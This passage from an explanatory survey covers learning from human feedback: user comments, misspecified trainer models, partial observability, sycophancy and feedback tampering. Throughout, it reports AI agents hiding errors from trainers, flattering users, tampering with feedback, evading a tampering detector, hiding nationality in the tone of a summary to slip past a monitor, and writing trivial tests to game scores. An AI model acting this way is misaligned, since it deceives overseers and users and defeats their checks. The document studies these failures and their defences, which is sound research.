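In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

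| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The comma gets nearly all of the negative signal, because the model should have ended its answer there. Once the comma is written, the rest of the sentence is probable even when the model is given the complaint. The program then makes each token more or less probable in proportion to its signal. COACH, the actor-critic method, makes the same kind of update, but it has to spread one button press over several recent actions, while here every token gets its own signal. As the comma becomes less probable, ending the answer after "YES" becomes more probable.

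Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. In their derivation, the average signal for an answer equals that reward minus a term that also depends on the answer, so an answer with a higher signal does not necessarily have a higher reward. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this argument.

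For these, they used about 50,000 replies from 14,000 real conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
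| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from the replies of ordinary people who were not trying to train a model. These people were talking to older models, so Qwen3-8B had to learn from answers it might never have given. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 in general chat but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. When the researchers trained it to copy the recorded answers, its chat score fell to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitation. They did not compare the method with one that turns the same replies into scores, so these tests don't show that learning from the words themselves is better.

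The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a summarising task where a model played both the user and the judge, the judge chose the adapted model over the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 replies. The simulated user had instructions to comment briefly on its preferences and nothing else, and few real users are so consistent.

A user who asks for a short answer today may want a long one tomorrow. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model keep a list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise it as evidence arrives. During training, the model is given this list both with and without the user's next reply. In a test with simulated comments, judges preferred Qwen3.5-4B trained this way to the original 88.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for self-distillation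 without the list. With Gemma4-4B, the list made almost no difference (86.3% against 87.0%).

### Whether real users' comments help

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of real complaints is useful. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers. Each cell in the table gives the score without the complaints, then the score with them.

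| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those questions less closely.

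How the researchers measured quality may also be part of the explanation. A language model graded the answers in both tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges often miss the improvements that comments produce. They had two models revise answers with and without real users' complaints. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one 53% with it and 26% without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

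These percentages are approximate because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its decisions on real complaints agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.81 when the researchers had planted the errors, but the judge still missed many fixes in those tests and preferred the larger model's fixed answer only 54.6% of the time. The study also measured revisions, not training, so it does not show that Liu and colleagues' models were better than their WildBench scores suggest. It does show that a designer who trains on comments should have people check whether the model still makes the mistakes users complained about.

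### What a comment adds to a score

A comment can carry much more information than a score. Luo and colleagues describe two answers, one redundant but correct and the other compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite changes. This advantage matters most when the agent almost never succeeds. Before training, Song and colleagues' model solved about one Binary Matrix problem in a thousand. Nearly every score would have been zero, but each comment could point to a different mistake.

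Comments can also make it easier to tell which action was responsible for an outcome. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies self-distillation to agents that take many steps, and gives the teacher a written diagnosis of each step, what happened next, and the final score. Performance was 1.0 percentage point lower when the teacher received only the diagnosis than when it received all three, and 4.5 points lower when it received only what happened next.

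When a program can grade a task and the agent sometimes completes it, scores are simpler than comments and may work just as well, as Luo and colleagues' results suggest. Comments are worth the extra effort when the agent often fails and the person commenting can explain why.

### How comments mislead

Some comments are hard to recognise as feedback. A user who repeats a question may be unhappy with the answer or may just want a different one. "Good answer, now continue from step 17" praises the answer but also points out that it is incomplete. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort every user message in a set of conversations into praise, complaint or neither, and it was right only 55.4% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method doesn't sort messages, but it still depends on how the model interprets them.

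Sarcasm can reverse a comment's meaning. If the trainer says, "Great, coffee on the rug again", a program that looks for positive words will credit the robot for crossing the rug. A language model that is given information about the spill is more likely to interpret the comment correctly, but none of these experiments measured this separately. Before training, a designer can write 20 sarcastic remarks about known mistakes and check that the signal for each mistake is negative.

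Other comments are not about the answer they follow. When Kleine Buening and colleagues tested replies unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero. But it was occasionally slightly positive, so the method may treat a user who gives up and changes the subject as mildly satisfied. A comment can also be about an earlier answer, which Liu and colleagues' method does not account for.

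Many comments are relevant but express only one person's preference. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not learn to give everyone vegan recipes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. A designer can use complaints that don't apply to everyone to adapt the model to the people who wrote them, but should not train a shared model on them.

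Users can also be wrong. If someone replies, "No, 7 × 8 is 54", and the model tends to defer to users, it will give the correct answer a lower probability after seeing the reply, and training will then lower that probability for everybody. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. A model that learns from pleasant comments can also learn to flatter users or steer them towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

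Hostile users are harder to deal with because their comments may be clear, relevant and consistent. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with harmful requests, apparently to encourage it to keep complying. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish such users from well-meaning ones. They suggest that the prompt containing the user's reply could also include principles for interpreting that reply, but they did not test this.

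A designer can test for both problems before using real replies. The designer takes questions the model answers correctly, adds replies that confidently insist on a wrong answer or praise a harmful one, and calculates the signal without training on it. If the signal favours the wrong or harmful answer, someone has to check the facts and screen out harmful requests before any replies reach the learning algorithm.

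## When the feedback does not say what the person wants

Suppose the trainer wants the coffee robot to use the corridor but presses "good" after it crosses the rug. The trainer may have meant "better than your last run", which the algorithm misread as approval of crossing the rug. Or the trainer may have made a mistake, such as noticing the time saved but forgetting how often the cup falls. The only camera may also point at the desk, so the trainer never saw half the coffee spill in the hall.

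A +1 from the trainer can mislead the agent because the algorithm has the wrong model of the trainer, because the trainer is wrong, or because the trainer cannot see what matters. The log contains the same +1 in all three cases, but a designer has to find out which one applies because they need different fixes. A second camera, for example, would help only when the trainer cannot see what matters. All three problems can occur even when the agent cannot influence the trainer.

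### How algorithms expect people to choose

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose the better option more often as the difference in value grows. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two runs, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Pref-GUIDE's formula in another form, with β added to set how consistently the person chooses the better run. When β is 1, the person chooses the better run 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is better by 3 points. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

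The algorithm infers the values from the choices. If people choose A 73% of the time, it calculates that A is 1 point better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that enough comparisons would determine the total reward of every run up to a constant, which is all an agent needs to find the best policy.

Real choices often break this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because they judge each pair on a different quality. No set of values can produce such a cycle. The survey also cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the kinds of trainer in a mixed group, so a reward fitted to the whole group may suit nobody in it.

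People also make systematic errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including giving losses more weight than equal gains and favouring immediate rewards. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared runs with the scores shown on screen. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring run because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy.

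Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that a realistic model has to let feedback vary with the person, the setting and time. One example is MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

Ignoring a person's bias can harm reward inference more than the bias itself. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the inferred reward much more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice. An algorithm that assumes the person saw both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

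### When a small error in the model does great harm

No designer will have a perfect model of the trainer, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model makes the agent learn a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one. The main results on this question are about *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from a person's actions. Corrections are the kind of feedback most similar to this, because they also specify actions.

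*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still lead the algorithm to infer a very wrong reward. The proof relies on a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the data, and such a person is unlikely in practice.

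The optimistic result rules out such people by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward (technically, is strongly log-concave). The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game. They also built a model of ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model approached the real players' behaviour, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

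Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how this work measures error. A very small reward function and its negative are numerically close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure how similarly two reward functions rank policies. By that measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

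In the coffee robot example, suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91. At 0.90, a potential-based bonus never changes which action is best, so the trainer's choices cannot rule out such a bonus, and the inferred reward may contain a huge one. If the corridor has a potential of 1,000, entering it adds 900 points and leaving it subtracts 1,000. At 0.90, the later loss is discounted to 900 and cancels the gain. At 0.91, it is discounted to 910, so the value of turning left drops from 9.1 to −0.9. Crossing the rug is still worth 6, so the robot crosses it. An even smaller error would have the same effect if the potential were large enough.

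By contrast, a wrong β does no harm in their analysis if it is the same for every choice, because it multiplies all the inferred values by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

These findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues inferred only a single number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, so the inferred reward could not include a hidden bonus. A neural network that can represent almost any reward could include one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even the right human model may not determine a reward that still works after the transition function or discount factor changes. The danger is therefore greatest when a designer fits a very flexible reward and then uses it in a new environment.

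### When the trainer is wrong

Random mistakes do limited harm if there is enough feedback. If five trainers each judge 70% of comparisons correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, compared with only 70% if they all make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias trainers in the same direction, and that checking whether they agree will not reveal the bias.

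Asking trainers to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. People did not notice the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. A confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, though the study does not measure how often real labels are wrong, since Wu made the swaps deliberately.

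Wu then trained reward models on real comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wrong labels did the most harm when the two answers were close in quality, which is probably where people make most of their mistakes.

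With half the labels reversed, the reward model was useless for picking the best of 64 answers. But the scores it gave the answers it picked still rose as it had more to choose from, so a designer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

### When the trainer sees only part of what happened

A trainer can still reward the wrong behaviour even if they are careful and the algorithm models them well. Lang and colleagues study an agent that sees everything and a trainer who sees only part of it. The trainer forms a belief about what happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF does not account for this belief, so it trains the agent to produce runs that look good to the trainer.

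In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and now has to install a second program. It can let error messages appear in the log or hide them. The trainer sees only the log. The numbers below use the paper's rewards, with a success rate of 80% and an extra penalty of 1 point for hiding a failure.

If the log contains nothing about the second program, the trainer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. The trainer therefore estimates the run's value as 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

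| Outcome | True value | Value to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with either action | 11 | 11 |
| Failure, with the error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, with the error hidden | −5 | −0.2 |
| Average if the agent shows errors | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | 7.8 | 8.76 |

The agent therefore learns to hide errors. In general, hiding benefits the agent when the trainer's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. In this example, the threshold is 83%. If the trainer does not mind the hiding itself, r is 0 and hiding benefits the agent unless the trainer is certain that a silent log means a failure. Simulated agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted threshold.

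Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent looks better than the best policy would and the trainer overestimates the agent more than they would the best policy. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

A trainer can also be too suspicious. If the installation succeeds only 30% of the time, trying it is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. But a trainer who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4 points. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation and show the likely error, to prove that it is hiding nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the trainer from underestimating it.

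Their main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that any given state always looks the same to the trainer. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference must be larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, so that policy must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both.

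Later work has tried to make the trainer's beliefs easier to describe. Lang and colleagues had represented them as probabilities over every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead use beliefs about a few features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, people watching a video sometimes praised a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball. If the algorithm had a model of their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it could credit the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré prove conditions under which such a model is enough to recover what the person wants. They suggest using large AI models to build it, but have not tested this.

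### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots can learn to flatter people even when each person only slightly prefers agreement. Suppose a chatbot agrees with mistaken users half the time, and people choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. With β at 1, the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.2 points higher. RLHF commonly aims for a policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and a small τ lets the policy move further from the original model. With τ at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the chatbot agrees 88% of the time.

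*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when a bias in people's choices causes training to make a model more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). It also proposes a constraint that prevents this increase but would not remove flattery the model had already learned.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

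OpenAI's model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Several of OpenAI's checks had missed the problem. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

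The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If users rate flattery highly, both the training and the trial will favour it. The ratings may have correctly recorded what people liked at that moment, which is different from what helped them. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

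OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment in it that removed the ratings but kept the other changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

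### Better models of the trainer

An algorithm can account for this if it is given what the trainer could see. Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. An algorithm given the simulated trainer's exact beliefs chose the right one in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

Knowing the trainer's beliefs is not always enough to infer their goal from the feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the trainer thinks both cases are equally likely, they give the same feedback whether they value each at 11 points or one at 2 and the other at 20, because both pairs average 11. More feedback of the same kind cannot distinguish these goals. Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback does determine the goal, small errors in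 the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal.

Horter and colleagues deal with biased judgements by lowering β for individual comparisons. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a bias, and the algorithm sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90% chance gets 0.02 and hardly affects the reward. Unlike a wrong β that is the same everywhere, this changes how much each comparison counts.

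In tests with three biased labels for every correct one, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. But the researchers constructed the biased labels, and they needed 20 checked examples of each bias to correct cases where the language model consistently misidentified the biased answer. The method would also miss any bias that the language model shares.

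Another option is to change how people give feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching people about a particular preference model made their choices fit it better. This can reduce misreading of their feedback, but it does not help people see a hidden error.

### Keeping several goals open

When the feedback fits several goals, the agent can consider them all and avoid actions that would be terrible under any of them. It can also ask about the point on which the goals differ. In the installation example, it would only need to ask, "Does it matter to you whether I hide errors?"

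This works only if the true goal is among those the agent is considering. If it isn't, more feedback can make the agent confident in the wrong one. Lang and colleagues show that some goals that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, and they leave open how to find the safe ones.

### More or different information

The most direct way to help a trainer who can't see enough is to show them more of what happened, but checking only some runs may not be enough. If the trainer inspects one run in five and gives every hidden failure found there its true value of −5, hidden failures average 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.16, which is still better than −4 for a reported one. To make hiding a failure worse than reporting it, the trainer would have to inspect more than 79% of runs or punish the hidden failures they find much more severely.

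*RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an answer before people rate it. Lang and colleagues consider only what the trainer misses during the run, whereas this method also covers later effects on the user. It might have helped with GPT-4o, since advice that feels supportive at first can look worse a week later. However, the quality of the feedback depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

### Help from other models

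A language model can read a full record that a person has no time to read. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, the monitor, to look for deception in everything the agent did, and another, the verifier, to check each accusation against the record. Each accusation that the verifier accepts lowers the agent's reward and raises the monitor's, so the monitor keeps learning as the agent changes.

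The penalty must, on average, exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. In the installation example, a hidden failure looks 3.8 points better than a reported one. The penalty for each hidden failure caught must therefore be more than 3.8 points if the monitor catches them all, and more than 7.6 if it catches half.

Li and colleagues trained small language models on role-playing, search and online shopping. Their method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the strongest competing method. In shopping, success without deception was up to 39.8% higher. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. But their guarantee holds only if the verifier's errors never make a false accusation score better than a true one. A monitor also can't find evidence missing from the record.

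Developers can also use other models to look for habits that a reward model wrongly encourages. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' judgements. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a similar experiment with short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

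They then had a language model read 32 recent answers every five training steps and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. The final counselling score rose to 3.80, still below that run's peak of 3.92, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not prevent the problem either.

Replacing human trainers with language models would introduce different errors. After language models had judged pairs of answers, Wu put social pressure on them, and the typical model gave up its original choice about 91% of the time. Language models are more useful for finding evidence that a person can check than for deciding what the person wants.

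### Finding the fault

Similar behaviour can have different causes, so a designer should run the test before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A trainer scores the same behaviour differently as the agent improves | Wrong model: the trainer is comparing it with recent behaviour | Mix old recordings with new ones and see whether the old scores change |
| Preferences go round in a cycle | Wrong model: a single score can't express them | Ask which quality decided each comparison |
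| The agent chooses badly in a new environment | Wrong model: the inferred reward depends on the assumed discount factor or transition function | Infer the reward again with slightly different assumptions and compare the agent's choices |
| Trainers agree with one another, but a new group disagrees with them | Trainer error with a shared cause | Have the first group judge a sample again under different working conditions |
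| The chatbot agrees with users who are wrong | Trainer error, or a rating of enjoyment misread as a rating of quality | Ask the same factual question with a correct and an incorrect opinion attached |
| Reported errors fall, but independent checks find as many failures as before | Limited view: hiding failures pays | Have the trainer score the same runs with the usual view and then with the full record |
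| The agent spends a lot of effort proving that it did the work | Limited view: the trainer is too suspicious | Show the trainer the true outcome and ask whether the proof was worth the effort |
| The reward rises while quality falls on a separate test | Any of the three | Have people with access to the full record compare early and late behaviour, and ask them to explain what got worse |

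## When the agent can influence the feedback it receives

A trainer can misjudge the coffee robot on their own, but the robot could also influence the feedback it receives. It could park a trolley in front of the hall camera, so that the trainer no longer sees the spills. If it can write to the file that stores the button presses, it could change a −1 to a +1. It could also play the trainer's favourite song at every delivery, which could lead the trainer to press "good" more often, whatever happened to the coffee.

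In each case, the robot's action raises its next score without improving the delivery. This is *feedback tampering*, and the robot doesn't need to intend it. If scores tend to be higher after the robot parks the trolley, the learning algorithm makes the robot more likely to park it.

An agent can influence the feedback it receives even when that feedback is non-physical. By definition, the trainer's signal doesn't affect the environment, but the robot's actions can still change the trainer, the camera or the file, as well as the coffee.

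### True and observed feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe this situation as a corrupt feedback process. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and asks the trainer about an action k. The environment moves to state s′.
2. The trainer's answer is the *true feedback*, δ(s,k).
3. The learning algorithm receives the *observed feedback*, c(s′, k, δ(s,k)), where c is whatever happens to the answer on the way.

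The observed feedback equals the true feedback unless tampering changes it. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, because the trainer judges what the agent just did.

No method can cope with every possible c. If the file always contains +1, the agent can learn nothing from it. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about:

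observed feedback = δ(s,k) + offset(s′)

Like TAMER, they also assume that the trainer gives *approval*, a judgement of an action that already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent can then set its discount factor to 0 and consider only the next score.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *decoupled approval*, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It takes one and asks the trainer for feedback on the other. The learning algorithm then uses this feedback to change the probability of the action the agent asked about.

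Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The trainer's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, the agent receives a score of 1 when it works and 0 + 10 = 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and tampers half the time. When it asks about working, it has tampered in half the cases, so the average score is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. When it asks about tampering, the average is 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Working scores 1 higher, which is the true difference.

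| Action the agent asks about | Ordinary training | Decoupled, if tampering raises every score | Decoupled, if tampering raises only the score for "tamper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the agent tampers with probability p, the two averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the difference stays at 1 however often it tampers. With policy gradients, the update is the same as in COACH, the actor-critic method, but applied to k instead of a. As in COACH, any amount that is the same for every action cancels out on average. The offset depends on the action the agent took, but the agent drew k independently of that action, so the average offset is the same for every k. A single score can still jump by 10 when the agent tampers, which makes learning noisier.

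The last column of the table shows where the method fails. If the agent edits the file so that every entry for "tamper" reads 10, asking about working gives 1 and asking about tampering gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues call an action like this self-aggrandising. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling may still help if the agent rarely chooses such actions. The example supports this. If the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 for working and 10p for tampering, so the update favours working as long as p is below 0.1. An agent that starts above that level will learn to tamper more and more.

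A simpler method is to have the trainer judge each action before the agent carries it out. The agent then cannot affect the score for that action, though it has to wait for the trainer at every step. Decoupling lets the trainer answer later, but the trainer has to judge an action that never happened by working out what it would have led to.

### An experiment with movable scores

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the run. The door opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. Feedback reaches the agent as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so the agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted a run as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed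 by more than 10.

| Agent | Runs with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the task reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard training on a reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent knocks into them by accident. Decoupling brought tampering down to that level.

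The fall in tampering from 18% to 6% is the best evidence for decoupling, because those two agents differed only in whether decoupling was used. The much larger fall from 78% to 18% is harder to interpret, because the standard agent received a different kind of feedback, planned further ahead and used a different learning algorithm. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Punishing tampering directly can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector caught every run with tampering by a previously unseen standard agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of runs.

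The approver in this experiment was a neural network that had already learned the value of each action in a version of the task without tampering. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge. The results therefore show that decoupling works when approval is accurate, but not whether people can judge hypothetical actions well enough.

### Looking one step ahead

The agent that received ordinary approval tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for them. With a discount factor of 0, it had no reason to set up a chance to tamper later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build a method on this effect in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

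At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is a prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent ignores rewards it might collect at later steps. It can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see at each step why that step helps.

MONA addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by combining several steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks.

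In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to be a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked for code that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged.

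Suppose the agent's code passes 70% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. The test score had a weight of 0.1 and the code score a weight of 1. Ordinary training therefore gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for writing thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for writing trivial ones. MONA gives 0.1 for either, because the code score doesn't count when the agent is writing tests. This removes the reason to write trivial tests without adding one to write thorough tests. In the experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

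In the second task, the same language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

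The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point, and a camera then ends the run. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and earn 2 points. The agent loses only 0.01 points per step and a run lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that counts all later rewards equally always does better by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises result files that Google DeepMind released. According to these files, the ordinary agent ended up cheating in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

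### What MONA costs, and where it stops working

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer who scored it that way would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

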